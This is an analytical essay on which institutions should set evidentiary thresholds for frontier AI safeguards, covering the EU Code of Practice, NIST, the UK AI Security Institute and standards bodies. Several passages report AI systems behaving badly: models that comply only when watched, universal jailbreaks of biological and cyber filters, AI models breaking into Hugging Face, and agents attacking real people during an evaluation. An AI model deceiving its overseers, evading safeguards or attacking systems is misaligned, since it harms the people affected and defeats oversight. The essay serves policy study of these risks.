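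In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards it needs, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Its inquiry had opened five weeks earlier by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind followed, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

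The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that Britain has no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Several others concern powers that only a state can grant: to demand access to a model, to require safety evidence before release, to make developers report incidents, and to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which the MPs point out does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public and company assessments differ. A university or a standards body acting alone would have the same problem, because a body that cannot compel evidence sees only what the developer chooses to show it. This part of the argument holds even if governments have no better judgment than anyone else.

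### Limits from regulators, proof from developers

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of catastrophe and judge whether developers have shown that they are below it. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. This burden of proof comes from industries such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

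Wasil and colleagues give example limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems; 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions or national security; and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. These are only illustrations, and a regulator would have to do more work before using them. The limits have no time period, and it is unclear whether they would apply to each developer or to the whole industry. If ten developers each ran a 1-in-100,000 risk every year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 1 in 1,000.

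Counting attacks cannot verify limits this strict, so the regulator would have to judge an argument built from several kinds of evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest evidence about the model's behaviour, its internal workings, how the developer trained it, and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. One of their tests uses two models that give identical answers to a chosen set of questions. One follows instructions, while the other does so only when it infers that someone is paying attention. To get credit for a tool that detects deception, a developer would have to tell the two apart from their internals alone, and perhaps then pick out an unknown number of deceptive models from among 100. A government could require this test without having any view on how the tool should work.

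Koessler and colleagues see a similar advantage in risk thresholds generally. A regulator that sets one does not have to prescribe filters or any other technique, so the rule does not lock in early methods. It can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for very different dangers, which helps developers spend their safety money where it reduces risk most. Older industries often set two limits. Above the upper one the risk is unacceptable, and between the two the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this test vague, but it gives a company a reason to keep improving a mitigation that already keeps risk below the upper limit.

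*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work the same way, with states deciding how much risk to accept and developers bearing the burden of proof. It adds the condition that states have enough expertise of their own to check developers' claims.

### The EU procedure, from risk tiers to the Model Report

The European Union has gone partway towards this. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show compliance another way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states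 that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, assesses compliance.

The chapter contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces in full. Suppose the company with the biological-weapons filter has signed and wants to sell its model in Europe.

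The company starts by writing a framework that sorts each systemic risk into tiers. Each tier must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, which makes it a capability threshold. For example, the lowest tier might cover a model that is no more useful than a textbook, the next a model that could guide a novice to a dangerous pathogen, and the highest a model that could help experts design a new one. Tiers are compulsory for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so the company has to plan for a model it has not built yet and estimate when it will reach that tier. The company also lists the mitigations each tier requires and explains why the tiers and mitigations together keep the risk acceptable. It must finish the framework at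 least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval.

Under Measure 4.1, the company must leave a safety margin when it compares its test results with its criteria. The margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and attackers who get around the mitigations or switch them off. Suppose the company requires that a skilled red team need at least 100 hours to break its filter, and the team needs 120. The filter passes without a margin, but fails if the company halves the measured time to 60 hours because attackers will learn from each other. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, so the company's choice of margin could decide whether the filter passes.

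Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding mitigations, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model, and then repeat the assessment. Unlike the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up in February 2026, this commitment has to satisfy a public authority as well as the company. It also contains no exception for a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker protections, though a company might try to write its competitors' behaviour into its own criteria for acceptable risk.

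The Code also covers who within the company makes these judgements. Under the Code, the duty to allocate responsibility for risk counts as fulfilled if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this part into a detailed checklist because it most needed clarification.

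### How strong the mitigation and its evidence must be

Commitment 5 requires mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning (further training). The company must take into account how it will release the model. This is sensible, because an attack that needs the model's weights, like the retraining by Maiwald and colleagues, matters much more for a company that publishes its weights than for one that keeps them on its own servers. But the Code sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of red-team hours, so "sufficiently" could cover a wide range of both.

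Under the Code, the more a company's decision relies on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the company must test it, including under attack. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the company is guarding against. The company must also consider how likely the mitigation is to become less effective later, which a simple refusal rate cannot show. The Code gives 20 business days as a guide to the testing time appropriate for most risks and methods.

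The Code's examples of sound method include using large enough samples and keeping test data out of training. The second practice still allows training on examples that resemble the test, as in the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, so a careful official would also have to ask how similar the training data was to the test.

Many of these duties require methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and places it above "best practice", which means the methods that developers of these models accept as best at the time. The evidentiary threshold can therefore rise without anyone redrafting the Code. If researchers publish a much stronger way to attack filters, last year's red-teaming may no longer be enough, even if every developer still accepts it.

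Someone still has to identify the forefront, which is hard for biological safeguards. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective, how they compare between models, or how they should strengthen as models become more capable. A developer accused of falling short could truthfully reply that there was no recognised method for it to use.

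The company also needs qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or an early search finds nobody suitable. If the search fails, the company must treat the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a fair way to handle a shortage of testers only if the extra uncertainty sometimes changes the decision.

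The company then reports all of this to the AI Office in a Model Report. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the same two requirements. The report must also describe each mitigation and its limitations, give all the relevant test results, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection prevents the company from choosing flattering examples, but even if none of the five showed a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 45%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to in order to learn much about a filter.

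The company must give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model but can leave out the full test results. So when the public gets the model, the AI Office may know why the company thinks its filter is good enough but not have the evidence. The Code has no step at which the office approves a release.

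The Code is stricter about keeping the report up to date. A company may have to revise its report after a serious incident, a material change in the model's abilities or the development of a better test method. If the revision is needed because the company deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new assessment before users get the changed version. It must also send the AI Office an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, explaining what changed and why.

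### Who picks the acceptable level of risk

The EU has kept the developer in charge of more decisions than the affirmative safety proposal would.

| Decision | Affirmative safety | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to tolerate | Regulator | Developer, which must justify its choice |
| What evidence counts | Regulator | Developer, within the state-of-the-art duty |
| Who runs the tests | Mostly the developer | Developer, usually with outside evaluators |
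| Who rules on the results | Regulator | Developer before release, with the AI Office able to challenge it |

The EU's choice not to set a numerical threshold is defensible. While estimates of AI risk remain unreliable, a number written into law would give a false impression of precision, and officials can more easily recognise a bad argument than choose a correct number.

The drawback is that two developers can accept different levels of risk and both comply, although the same Europeans bear the risk from both. The democratic argument for government control is mainly about who chooses the acceptable level of risk, and the EU has left that choice to companies, subject to review. The Code is therefore good evidence that a government can make developers explain themselves, but much weaker evidence that a government can decide how much risk is acceptable.

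The review also depends on officials noticing where a developer made a choice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that many value judgements look like technical method. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes when measuring its capabilities, assuming the model could have done the tasks it declined. This guards against underestimating the model but sometimes overestimates it. OpenAI also released Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. OpenAI disclosed both facts, but nothing required it to present either as a choice.

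Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements are unavoidable, such as deciding when to stop testing. Developers would record what they decided at each point and on what principle. The office would not dictate the answers, but it could see which companies were outliers and ask why.

That can change what a result means. The leaky filter that lets through one request in 200 passes a single 300-request test about 22% of the time. If the company runs the test up to five times with fresh requests and stops at the first clean run, it has about a 72% chance of getting one, even though the filter is no better. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers may blame each failure on a faulty test, fix the test and try again. The Code's demand for all relevant results should reveal the failed runs, and developers must keep records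 of key decisions for the AI Office to request. But an official has to know that there is something to request, and a standard question about the decision to stop testing would solve that problem.

### Biological tests that officials cannot compare

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that evaluations of biological risk, the risk that worries many governments most, are difficult to compare across developers because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, one company might compare novices who use its model with novices who use a search engine, while another might compare them with novices who have only a textbook. The second company would probably report a bigger improvement even if the two models were identical, and its result would look more cautious only because of the study design.

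GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the public version of a model and give less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which vetted customers may get weaker safeguards. Safeguards can make a large difference to results, as SecureBio found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its biological classifiers. If the AI Office received only the results with full safeguards, it would know very little about the risk from customers with weaker ones.

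GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, published tests of how well safeguards resist misuse, and a named response for each capability threshold. GovAI thinks developers can act on many of these under the existing Code, but some need new guidance or a revised text. A common format would be a modest reform with a large effect, because even before agreeing on a minimum, officials could ask why one company's filter gives way in ten hours and a competitor's lasts for 100.

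### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain the access it needs to do so, order corrective measures, and impose fines (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). It can also require a developer to take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, whereas California's law allows at most $1 million per violation.

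The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about the duties that apply only to them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests the same week but would not name the recipients. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026), puts the number of recipients above 30 and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them.

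The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models. It had some reason to want sources other than AI companies' public announcements. Gao reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

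Asking for information is a small use of these powers. The AI Office will face a harder task when it rejects a developer's reasons for accepting a risk, because it will then have to explain what reasons would have been good enough. If the office publishes a few such decisions, they could define "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" much more precisely than the drafters did.

The Hugging Face incident also points to a limit on the office's reach, because it involved an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and Huxiu's commentator argues that the Act's main duties may therefore not cover a model like this one. Stan, however, says the Commission has the power to evaluate models before release. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout development. If the narrower reading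 of the Act is right, some of the most important mitigations, such as isolating a model during training, depend on the Code, which companies were free not to sign.

### Whether officials know enough

Few people can judge whether a red team was good enough, and AI companies pay them very well. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter raised this problem in 2025, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. They called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for the whole team implementing the Act to reach 200. They praised the existing staff but wrote that they were few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow frontier developments.

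Whether 100 people would be enough depends on how many companies they supervise. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, which would give the unit roughly 7 to 20 people for each. But they also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would meet the 10^25 criterion within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

Governments can reply that they need not do all the work. Developers have to produce the evidence, and checking an argument takes fewer people than building one. Officials can also hire help. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The drafters cited Britain's AI Security Institute as proof that a state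 can compete for skilled staff. The institute recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government rates and hiring much faster than usual.

This is a reasonable answer, but the pool of experts is so small that the same organisations fill several roles. SecureBio, which is developing tests for the AI Office, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. GovAI, which criticises how developers report biological risks, belongs to the same consortium. Neither fact suggests misconduct. But a government that relies on outside specialists to tell it what counts as good evidence lets them set part of the threshold, and it needs enough staff of its own to notice when their advice is poor.

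### Whether governments would hold the line

Governments have their own reasons to find the evidence sufficient. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and it argues for regulation largely on the grounds that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. The EU Code's objectives include AI uptake and support for innovation, as well as protecting health and safety. A minister who expects growth from AI, or who fears that a developer will invest elsewhere, faces some of the same pressure as a chief executive.

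European governments have already relaxed other parts of the AI Act. According to Gao, an amending law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (a separate category from general-purpose models) to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Member states have been slow as well. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was the previous August.

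The best reply is that loosening a law is a public process. The EU had to amend a law to postpone those deadlines, so opponents could read the proposal, argue against it and hold named politicians responsible. Anthropic, by contrast, changed the security standard for its own model with a footnote eight days before announcing that it had met it. A public process doesn't prevent bad decisions, but it makes them harder to make unnoticed. This reply is weaker for the AI Office's everyday judgements. Developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as managing the risk requires, so outsiders may never learn that an official accepted a thin safety margin.

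Fixing criteria early could also help officials resist pressure to loosen them. A regulator that announced in March that a biological filter must withstand 200 hours of expert attack would find it awkward to accept 50 hours in June because a popular model was waiting to be released. The EU has so far required developers to write their tiers in advance but has not made an equivalent commitment itself.

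### Companies and models beyond the border

The House of Commons committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. A British or European threshold might therefore bind only the companies that choose to come under it.

The EU regulates access to its market, so its rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company has its headquarters. Few large developers would want to give up so many customers, which gives the AI Office influence over American companies. It can demand a Model Report from a developer in San Francisco and fine the developer if the report is inadequate.

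Controlling market access works better against some harms than others, though. If a model gives European customers bad medical advice, the EU can remove it and the harm in Europe largely stops. If a model helps someone on another continent start a pandemic, Europeans are exposed whether or not the model was sold in Europe. Models with published weights are even harder to control, because a recall order cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded, and the committee observes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more models this way. In these cases, a national threshold protects people only if other countries adopt a similar one. The MPs have therefore opened a call for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which they want Britain to pursue while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

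## The case for public testing institutes: NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

A government that lacks the expertise to judge a red team can set up a laboratory that has it, as Britain and the United States have done. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American laboratory is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute in January 2025, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

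A laboratory like this could know almost as much about a filter as the developer does, without gaining anything from the model's release. Developers can show its staff prototypes and internal documents they would never publish. The staff can also stay out of the political decision by reporting, for example, that a filter lasts ten hours against skilled attackers, and letting ministers or a regulator decide whether the remaining risk is too high.

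The UK government's plan for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, noted that developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency. It also argued that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what the builder would be missing, and much of that is secret. A public institute can also attack every company's models with the same people and methods. The AI Security Institute adds that repeating its tests lets governments track safeguards over time.

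Secrecy can also prevent manipulation, which is why the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, according to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association. This addresses the problem that Kutasov and colleagues ran into, where training on cases like the test improved the score much more than the behaviour. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the test, so they have to trust the institute's competence. techUK also said that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", so it never set out to rule on whether a mitigation was good enough.

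### What NIST asks for and what it leaves open

NIST's best-known document on the subject, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary and does not prescribe risk tolerance. Under the framework, an organisation should show that a system's residual risk is within the organisation's own tolerance. The framework also calls for development to stop where catastrophic risks are present until someone can manage them "sufficiently", but it does not define that word. The company with the biological-weapons filter could therefore follow the framework with T set at almost any level.

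The more detailed guidance is in NIST's AI 800 series. The document most relevant to the filter is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), whose latest version is a second public draft from January 2025. It outlines voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and mitigating risks to public safety and national security throughout a model's life. After more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, NIST added an appendix on model evaluations. A developer that follows the draft will have measured misuse risk and acted on it, but the draft sets no minimum result that a safeguard must achieve.

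NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft open for comment until March 31, 2026. The draft covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring, and aims to make their results valid, transparent and reproducible. Following it would make a test of 300 dangerous requests easier to repeat and compare. But because the requests are fixed, even a perfectly run benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker could succeed by repeatedly rewording a request.

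AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers how to estimate the uncertainty in a test score. NIST applied a family of statistical models to results from 22 language models and found that, in many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Such statistical models can account for similarities between test questions, which matters a great deal when testing filters. Suppose a filter is tested on 300 requests made up of ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and it either blocks every wording of an idea or blocks none. The test then has only ten independent trials. If the filter blocks everything, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 26%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

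In August 2026 NIST published another draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This approach makes sense because NIST's readers use everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. However, it does not help an official compare two companies' filters, because both companies can follow the method properly and still design different tests.

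Other public institutes have stopped at about the same point. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, excludes adversarial tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. So the institutes have made some progress towards agreeing how to run a benchmark and record the results, but they have agreed on much less about what would show that a filter works.

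CAISI also evaluates models' safety and capabilities itself, and it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so the public could not know what evidentiary threshold, if any, it contained.

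### The British institute's five steps

AISI has gone further than NIST on safeguards. Its February 2025 principles set out five steps for developers, and a template turns these into questions to answer.

In the first step, stating the requirement, the company with the biological-weapons filter would commit to preventing novices from getting help with such a weapon. The second step is a plan that lists the safeguards in three groups. System safeguards, such as the filter, stop people with access to the model from getting dangerous answers. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working, for example by retraining the filter on new jailbreaks. The principles don't cover security against theft, so a company could satisfy them and still have a model that is easy to steal.

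The developer then gathers evidence. The AI Security Institute accepts several kinds, including red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It considers third parties important at this stage, but they may either collect evidence themselves or assess what the developer has collected. Collecting evidence provides much more scrutiny, because an outsider trying to break the filter for a bounty can find a weakness that nobody at the company thought of. Someone reviewing the company's test report may find only mistakes in the report.

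The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, and in the fifth the developer judges the evidence and the plan together. Excellent red-team results would therefore not be enough without a plan to test again. The institute also sees value in publishing a redacted version of the developer's reasoning.

These steps would improve most of the safety documents developers publish now. They specify the form of the argument but not how many hours a filter must last, and the developer makes the final judgement.

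### From hours of attack to expected harm

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the question of which metrics developers should use for safeguards and what thresholds on those metrics would correspond to a given level of risk. One possible answer is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at AISI.

The calculation starts with curves showing how many requests the red team got answered against hours spent. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. In the main test, the system doesn't ban attackers but notifies them when it would have. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, which determines how much time each ban adds.

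To turn the curves into risk, Clymer and colleagues need four estimates from experts:

- a, the number of attempts at the weapon each year
- D, the expected damage if an attempt succeeds
- how long people are willing to keep trying
- how likely an attempt of a given length is to succeed without the assistant.

Experts also use tests of the model to estimate its effect without safeguards. The annual risk is then

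a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

where the average is over the different lengths of time that people are willing to spend. The developer works this out with and without the protected assistant, and the difference must stay below T.

The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards the novice also needs E(r) days of attacking to get those r answers, so

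chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten attempts a year and a successful one kills 1,000 people on average. Eight of the attempts last 50 days and two last 200. A novice makes three requests a day, and according to the red team's curves, each answer takes half a day of attacking to get. This adds a day and a half of work for each day's worth of answers, so progress that used to take one day takes two and a half. A 50-day attempt with the protected assistant therefore gets only as far as a 20-day attempt with the unprotected one, and a 200-day attempt gets only as far as an 80-day one.

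| | Chance that a 50-day attempt succeeds | Chance that a 200-day attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 20 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 280 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 48 |

The safeguards prevent most of the harm, and the protected assistant adds 28 expected deaths a year to the 20 that would have happened without it. If T is 30, the company may release the model. But if the experts had thought that four attempts in ten would last 200 days, the assistant would add 46 expected deaths a year with an equally strong filter, and the company would not be allowed to release it.

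In this example the red team measured only the half-day per answer. Almost everything else came from expert judgement, so whoever chooses the experts strongly influences the result. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think such a model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right because a reviewer can at least find the guess that decides the outcome and argue about it, which is much harder to do when a company just calls its filter "sufficiently robust".

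Some of the assumptions look too generous to the developer. In the real product, the developer retrains the safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, it also retrains them each time an attacker has obtained three answers. The justification is that experts think a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. But someone with a working universal jailbreak could ask hundreds of questions in one evening and save the answers for later. The test wouldn't capture this, because the developer would patch the jailbreak after the third answer.

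The safety case also covers what happens after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example inputs, risk took three months to pass the threshold T, because novices need a long time to turn answers into a weapon. The developer's one-month limit for fixing the problem or restricting access left two months to spare. A month would be far too long for an attack that someone could complete within a few days, as might be true of some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

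### AISI's test of OpenAI's biological safeguards

CyberScoop reported that AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. A team with expertise in both red-teaming and biosecurity looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the protections against biological misuse.

OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The team could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI switched off selected mitigations so that the testers could examine the others separately. Few outsiders could have got this much access from a company, and it makes the evidence much better. A tester who sees only the finished product may learn that an attack failed without learning which layer stopped it or how close it came to succeeding.

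The team submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its engineering, policies or classifiers, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post. OpenAI also checked improvements to its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks the team had found.

This is good evidence that a public laboratory can make safeguards stronger, but weaker evidence that the safeguards were strong enough by August, because a count of repaired faults does not show how many remain or how long a new attacker would need to find one. To support a claim about residual risk as Clymer and colleagues propose, the testers would have had to record the hours they spent and the answers they obtained, and then attack the repaired version in the same way.

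A later round of testing shows why the repaired version matters. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. The institute's red team is plainly skilled. It also broke the safeguards on the then-newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking advice from it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

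### Developers can withhold their models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

The next gap came on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House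 Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI can therefore lose access even when a developer is willing to cooperate.

AISI still has some access. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested the model before release with its cyber classifiers turned off and found that it attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. On December 2, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built to test hacking ability.

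Still, a threshold that relied on AISI's tests would currently apply only to models that developers submit to the institute. A developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to submit its model, so the institute could have the best evidence about the least worrying products. A legal duty to provide access would solve this for companies that Britain can compel, but American companies would still be subject to the US government.

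The institute can also lose the ability to test. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. Its staff had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its evaluations. By October 1 it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was the right decision, but if companies had needed results from those tests before releasing a model, they would have had to wait, or the government would have had to waive the requirement.

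### Testing without a veto

AISI's testers broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round and expected others to find similar attacks. OpenAI released the model after dealing with the attacks they had reported. The release may have been reasonable, since a universal jailbreak that takes a skilled team hours might take a novice months, and the harm might be modest. But OpenAI made that judgement, and AISI had no power to overrule it.

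The US government's role is less clear. A White House official told CNBC in July 2026 that the administration does not approve companies' releases. But two people familiar with the matter said it had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A government that controls early access can delay or narrow a release without stating what evidence would satisfy it.

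One argument against giving a testing laboratory a veto is that developers may share more with it if it doesn't have one. OpenAI may have been willing to hand over prototypes and switch off mitigations partly because AISI's findings could not block the launch. If AISI could refuse permission, the company's lawyers would probably want to review every file first. The separate regulator that the Commons committee called for would keep testing apart from approval. This might preserve some of the openness, but developers would soon realise that anything they showed the laboratory could reach the regulator.

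### When the government changes its mind

A public laboratory is independent of the companies it tests, but it depends on the government that pays for it. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers oversee its budget and priorities. In February 2025 they changed the word "Safety" in its name to "Security".

The American centre has had a much harder time. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

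The centre's officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office, and the administration planned to move three senior officials there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that they have, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed a laboratory's conclusions if it publishes nothing.

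The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same standard could apply to the testing centre. Some people think its move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and money. With more money, it could test more models, but the public would learn little from those tests unless the centre started publishing again.

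## The case for standards bodies, public and industry-run

Public laboratories have not agreed on what result would show that a filter works. Standards bodies routinely work out agreements of this kind by bringing together companies, officials, academics and users to write down how to do something and then vote on the text.

Suppose one company reports that its biological-weapons filter withstood 100 hours of attack, and a competitor reports 40. The first company may have added up the hours of ten testers who each worked alone for ten hours, while the second may have had a team working together for a week. The competitor's filter could easily be better. If a standard fixed who attacks, what they know about the filter and how to count their time, a regulator or an insurer could compare the two numbers without first studying each company's methods.

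A standards committee can draw on more people than any one developer or ministry employs, and its draft has to withstand objections from the companies that will follow it and from their rivals. If the standard is good, a parliament can give legal force to a technical rule that its own staff could not have written.

Safe makers have worked this way for decades. Under UL 687, a standard from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, a safe earns the rating TL-30 if professional testers cannot get into it in 30 minutes of working time. The testers study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand and use drills, saws and other common tools, so the rating is an evidentiary threshold based on an adaptive attack. An AI filter would be harder to rate. A burglar who has opened one safe still has to work to open the next, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online,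 and the filter's rating then means very little until the company fixes it.

### How a European standard gains legal force

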